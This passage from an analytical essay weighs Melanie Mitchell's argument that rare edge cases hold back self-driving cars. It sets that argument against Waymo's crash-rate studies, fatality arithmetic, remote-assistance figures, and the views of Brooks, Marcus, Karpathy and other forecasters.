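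This is a better account than a list of snowmen and tumbleweeds, and it explains how a car can fail at something as common as a school bus. It also agrees with what the engineer Henry Liu, who runs a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper. Liu said that in "like 95%" of cases where a self-driving car has an accident or hands over control, the situation is routine for humans. (He was speaking loosely, and Zipper gives no data behind the figure.)

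Koopman writes that unless some equipment is defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. Under that definition, no accident could count against the claim that edge cases are the main obstacle. Testing Mitchell's claim that rare situations hold the cars back therefore requires asking how rare each situation was on the road. By that measure, the cases of the towed pickup and the flying pedestrian support her claim, but those of the school buses and the Santa Monica child do not.

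Koopman's remedy is remote assistance, which he thinks robotaxis will need for a long time. He says it works only if the car detects when it needs help and the helper can see what has happened, has the time and authority to act, and responds correctly. The Cruise car did not detect that it needed help. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, so a car may fail to request help in the situations where it most needs it.

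### Crash rates

Individual accidents cannot show whether the cars are safer than people overall. The most detailed comparison is by Waymo's own employees. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes in which anybody reported an injury, an airbag went off or someone was seriously hurt. The largest reduction was at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

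Waymo has since extended the comparison to 127 million miles, and its director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that the company had achieved "more than a ten-fold reduction" in crashes with serious injuries or worse.

Waymo paid for this work, chose the methods and supplied the mileage. Liu told Zipper that he had yet to see an unbiased, transparent analysis, and that outsiders lack the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crashes and their locations. Some of the other objections are better than others:

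- Liu says it is unfair to compare Waymo with human driving in general, because its cars have mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Kusano and colleagues largely met this by matching roads and places.
- Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty. If the other half carry one passenger, the average is half a person per car, against one and a half in a taxi with a driver, so a third as many people are there to be hurt. This must flatter the injury figures somewhat. It can't explain the drop in airbag crashes, or in injuries to pedestrians.
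- Koopman and Liu both note that the software keeps changing. A record built up by old versions may not hold for the next one, and Koopman would restart the count after each major update.

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, has suggested that a faulty update may have caused the school-bus problem. Waymo did not directly address this when Zipper asked.

Even so, a reduction of 80% or 90% is large enough that considerable bias in the comparison would not eliminate it. If the true human rate for comparable driving were half of Waymo's benchmark, a 90% reduction would still be an 80% reduction.

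### Why deaths cannot settle it yet

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, made a simpler comparison for Zipper. After 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo looks worse, but Raifman and Koopman agree that the mileage is too low to draw a conclusion.

The arithmetic supports them. US traffic deaths have been falling, and NHTSA's estimates for 2025 come to about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 90 million. The table gives the expected number of deaths at that rate and at half that rate.

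| Miles driven | Expected deaths at the US average | Expected deaths at half the average |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 270 million | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 billion | 22 | 11 |

Average drivers covering 127 million miles would have two or more deaths about 41% of the time, by chance alone. Over 270 million miles, Waymo's latest reported total, they would have two or fewer about 42% of the time. A count of two is therefore consistent with a fleet as deadly as human drivers or one half as deadly. But over 2 billion miles, average drivers would have 11 or fewer deaths less than 1% of the time. Koopman also estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in five and a half years at its present pace.

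Raifman's calculation is also unfair to Waymo in one respect. One of the two crashes was a seven-car pile-up in San Francisco. The national rate counts the death in that crash once for all seven cars, but his calculation attributes it entirely to Waymo. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash.

Victor accepts that there are too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, so Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which are more frequent. But the combined figure could improve even if the death rate did not. This would happen if the cars avoided most ordinary collisions but had a few catastrophic ones of a kind human drivers don't have, which is roughly what someone who accepts the long-tail argument would fear.

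### Hit from behind

Mitchell's remark in 2021 that self-driving cars are most often hit from behind has held up fairly well. In 2024 the journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed Waymo's 23 most serious crashes and found that in 16 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In one of the two fatal crashes, in Tempe, a motorcyclist also hit a Waymo from behind.

Her explanation, needless braking, is less well supported. If needless braking were common, other drivers should rear-end Waymos more often per mile than they rear-end one another. Kusano and colleagues analyzed front-to-rear collisions separately and found no significant excess. Being hit from behind probably makes up so much of Waymo's record because its cars cause so few other kinds of crash.

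### Counting repeats

Crash rates measure the total harm the cars do, whatever the cause. A fleet could halve its crashes, and the rate alone would not show whether all the remaining ones had bizarre causes. Accident reports give causes, but only for the cases that drew attention, and they don't show how many odd situations the cars handled without trouble.

A count of how many errors repeat earlier ones, as in the invented example above, would be better evidence on the long tail. Waymo's public record contains many repeats, such as the 19 school buses in Austin and the construction zones that got its cars barred from California's freeways. The company had already met these problems and failed to fix them. But regulators mostly act on patterns, so one-off failures are less likely to appear in that record. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many of its cars' errors are repeats.

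## How Mitchell and other forecasters have judged the prediction since

Mitchell has continued to write about brittleness and common sense, but she has said little about self-driving cars since 2023. A search of her essays, talks and interviews found no comment on Waymo's taxis.

Mitchell (2023) opened *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, a column for the journal Science, with a Tesla that kept braking at the same spot for no obvious reason. Its driver then noticed a billboard there showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The column came out 17 days after California suspended Cruise's permits, but it names neither Cruise nor Waymo. She argued that AI systems lack "world models", internal models of what causes what, which people use to predict the results of their actions.

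She allowed that training might produce such models. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. They could then use the network's internal activity to work out which pieces were where, and they showed that the network used this information to predict legal moves. Mitchell thought this was a long way from a model of the real world, and left open whether current methods would produce one. If they did, a car could learn something like common sense from examples, which she had thought unlikely in 2019.

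The billboard is weak evidence about Waymo. The mistake dates from 2021, and the system that made it was driver assistance, which relied mainly on cameras and had a person at the wheel to correct it. A Waymo car also has lidar and a detailed map to check a supposed stop sign against. (It can't ignore every sign that is missing from the map, because a road worker may be holding a real one.)

Mitchell used the billboard again in a talk in Denver in February 2024. In an interview afterwards for *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert* (Huckins, 2024), she said that self-driving cars don't know what to do in a situation they haven't seen before, "like a construction site". Waymo's cars were later barred from California's freeways because of construction zones. But construction zones are so common that a lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

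Two months later Mitchell told the newspaper El País that self-driving cars "are not with us yet", partly because they make mistakes a human rarely would. Waymo was already selling driverless rides, so her remark was false of robotaxis, though true of the Level 5 car she had described to Rutt. She didn't specify which she meant. She also said that a car can avoid mistakes like the billboard one only by understanding the world as people do. That claim is firmer than anything in her 2021 paper and probably too strong, since a car could catch this particular mistake by checking a map, without knowing what a billboard is.

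Mitchell's later work is mostly about language models. No title from August 2024 onwards in *Essays and Book Reviews*, the list on her website, mentions cars. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, repeats that AI systems are brittle and lists some failed forecasts, such as Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. It leaves out the forecasts about self-driving cars that opened her 2021 paper, perhaps only because it is about chatbots.

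In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell said of the progress made by training on human language and images, "I never would've dreamed it." Strogatz reminded her of the Breakout program and asked whether machines still failed to transfer their skills to anything new. She replied that the program had learned a single game, whereas language models are "trained on everything", so in some sense they don't have to transfer anything. She still held that things that are easy for people are hard for machines. Neither she nor Strogatz mentioned self-driving cars.

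Her reply is still relevant to driving, because broader training, such as Waymo attempts with Gemini, leaves fewer situations that are new to a car. But nothing Mitchell has said shows whether she would now defend, amend or drop the old argument.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks's predictions are easier to judge because he gave dates. On 1 January 2018, he listed self-driving developments and the earliest year he thought each could happen, and he has reviewed the list every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that he had done well but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

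| Brooks's prediction | Not before | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks said in 2024 that Cruise's service did not count, because remote staff intervened, and assumed the same of Waymo |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo serves 14 or 15 cities, but with dedicated taxis |
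| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even if only in part of a major US city | 2032 | Brooks says Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but withholds the verdict |

Of the predictions, the one for 2032 looks most likely to be wrong. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo seemed to have reached the 2032 milestone eight years early, but that "There are humans in the loop". He calls this kind of verdict "hemming and hawing". He adds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off right at his house.

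Brooks also tells a story that resembles the examples in Mitchell's book. In November 2025 a delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift gate. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it until it backed off, and it tried twice more before turning round, he presumes with remote help. He writes that any human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned round. This is one anecdote, and the car yielded to him each time. But the car needed to work out what the people in front of it were doing, which is the ability Mitchell said was missing, rather than recognise a strange object.

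Brooks's case for withholding judgment depends on how much the cars rely on people. He wrote that remote staff are believed to help every few miles. California's count is one assisted stop every 206 miles, so that can be true only if the count leaves out nearly all requests for help.

Brooks has a better point about the parts of a taxi driver's job other than driving. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to shut a door that a passenger left open, and other people clean the cars and plug them in. A taxi driver does all of this as part of the job. Mitchell makes a similar argument in a Yale Review piece on AI and employment, where she says that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Brooks is mainly concerned with cost, and he expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money.

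### Marcus on edge cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, came closest to Mitchell's reasoning. He wrote *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* in August 2023, days after California approved round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco for Cruise and Waymo. In it he quoted his own remark from a 2016 interview that the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. He conceded that snow and rain had since become less of a problem, but said that edge cases had not gone away. A driverless car had just got stuck in wet concrete, and about ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," he wrote, and he called the expansion an accident waiting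 to happen.

Seven weeks later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, so Marcus was right about Cruise. But Waymo received the same approval on the same day, and its crash record since then has been good. Marcus is probably right that cars will always encounter something new, but he inferred danger from this, and a car in wet concrete is mostly a nuisance. A lost connection is also not an edge case in his sense, since better reasoning would not restore the signal, though it might help the car get out of the road.

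Marcus mocked an optimist who had posted that all we got was "self-driving cars, slightly late". Three years later, the optimist's description has proved more accurate than the prediction of chaos, at least for Waymo's customers.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the billboard incident. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was "not even near done". The late-2025 essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes him at length.

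Karpathy's demonstration ride in a Waymo around 2014 went perfectly, and he thought the technology was close. He now explains the delay as a "march of nines". Going from 90% to 99% reliability cuts failures tenfold, as does going from 99% to 99.9%, and in his experience each step takes the same amount of work. He thinks Tesla managed two or three of these steps in his five years there.

The required number of nines depends on what the percentage measures. Russell Ong, of the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers had learned the bar is closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. If that figure were the share of miles driven without a failure, a car would fail every 33,000 miles, and Waymo's fleet would fail about 180 times a week.

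Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is more optimistic than the long-tail argument. In the invented region with 10,000 equally common kinds of odd event, each nine does take the same number of miles, because every 23 million miles cuts the unseen share tenfold. But real events are not equally common. Testing turns up the more frequent ones first, so each nine can take ten times as many miles as the one before, or more. The work per nine stays constant only if engineers improve their methods about as fast as the remaining events get rarer.

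His other reasons were that Waymo's cars were uneconomical, which he said was why it ran few of them, and that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight. He said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. But by February 2026 Waymo had one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, so it had removed most of the people.

Karpathy counts self-driving as "done" when people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo is far from that. Its 4,488 cars are about one in 58,000 of the cars on American roads, using Brooks's total of roughly 260 million. The best reply is that fleet size measures adoption. Even a flawless and cheap robotaxi would take many years to replace private cars, so a small fleet is weak evidence about edge cases. Karpathy also expected Tesla's approach to scale better than Waymo's, and so far it has not.

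The essay that quotes him argues that a shortage of vehicles doesn't explain the small fleet. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, yet in August 2025 it had about 2,000 cars in service. The writer strongly suspects that Waymo's engineers tailor the software to each street, which could never work for the whole world. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but it is harder to believe now because Waymo has since more than doubled its fleet and is opening cities much faster.

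Waymo's own engineers agree with the critics about where the difficulty lies. One of them, Vincent Vanhoucke, is quoted in the essay as saying in February 2025 that the long tail "kind of dominates the equation" of which problems Waymo has to solve. He said that something a driver meets once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or month. This is good support for Mitchell's claim that rare situations are the main obstacle, because Waymo has little to gain from exaggerating them.

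### A sceptic who changed sides

*I was wrong about self-driving*, a newsletter post written as Waymo began test drives in New York with people at the wheel, is a rare full retraction. The writer had expected edge cases to keep driverless cars out of chaotic places and limit them to settings such as retirement communities and college campuses. The writer says they changed their mind because the technology improved much faster than they expected.

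The writer had also assumed that the public would not forgive a single collision and that local politics would block the cars. The writer considers the fear about the public partly right, since any crash that involves a Waymo becomes a news story about Waymo, but there were fewer crashes than expected. The retraction is fair, but it covers only robotaxis in cities. The writer had doubted that the cars would get near perfect in all conditions, and Waymo has yet to run a paid service through a snowy winter.

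### What counts as self-driving

Much of this disagreement is about whether a service with a limited operating area and remote assistance counts as self-driving. Marcus said in 2023 that no truly self-driving cars existed, because every one had either a safety driver or a remote helper. Each side accuses the other of changing the standard.

The critics have changed their criteria somewhat. Brooks's prediction for 2032 explicitly allowed for a restricted area, and its wording did not rule out remote assistance. He objected to remote assistance after the services had appeared, and now says it is "not what level 4 promises". But SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels, distinguishes advising a car from driving it remotely, and allows a Level 4 car to receive advice. Brooks says the original idea was a car without "a remote driver offering control inputs", and he accepts that Waymo's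 staff do less than that.

The industry moved its target further. Brooks recalls that it first promised a family car that would take its owner anywhere, and now it promises a taxi. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late. Waymo also plays down the help its cars get. A column carried by ArcaMax sets Brooks's complaint beside the company's claim that its technology is "always in control from pickup to destination". That may be literally correct, since the software can reject advice, but during the San Francisco power cut Waymos held up traffic while they waited for replies.

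Mitchell is less open to the charge than either side, because she predicted this redefinition in 2019.

Other writers think the definition matters less than whether the cars are safer than people. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, points to the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024 and calls the human driver "the control group". Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames slow adoption on drivers' illusion that they are all above average. Whether the cars are safer than people is the right test for deciding whether to allow robotaxis. It doesn't affect Mitchell's argument, because she had already granted that self-driving cars might reduce accidents.

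A Semafor column, written after a Waymo reportedly ran over a cat, does contradict Mitchell, arguing that good driving doesn't take "really any kind of intelligence". That is too strong, given how the car outside Brooks's house behaved. But if it is even roughly true of ordinary trips, a company can automate nearly all of them and leave the rest to people.

Remote assistance matters more to Mitchell's long-tail argument than how the cars are labeled. When a car stops and a person tells it what to do, that person may be supplying the common sense that Mitchell said the software lacked. The rate of human intervention, which Brooks proposed as a measure, is therefore a better test of her argument than any definition, especially if companies also reported what each request was about.
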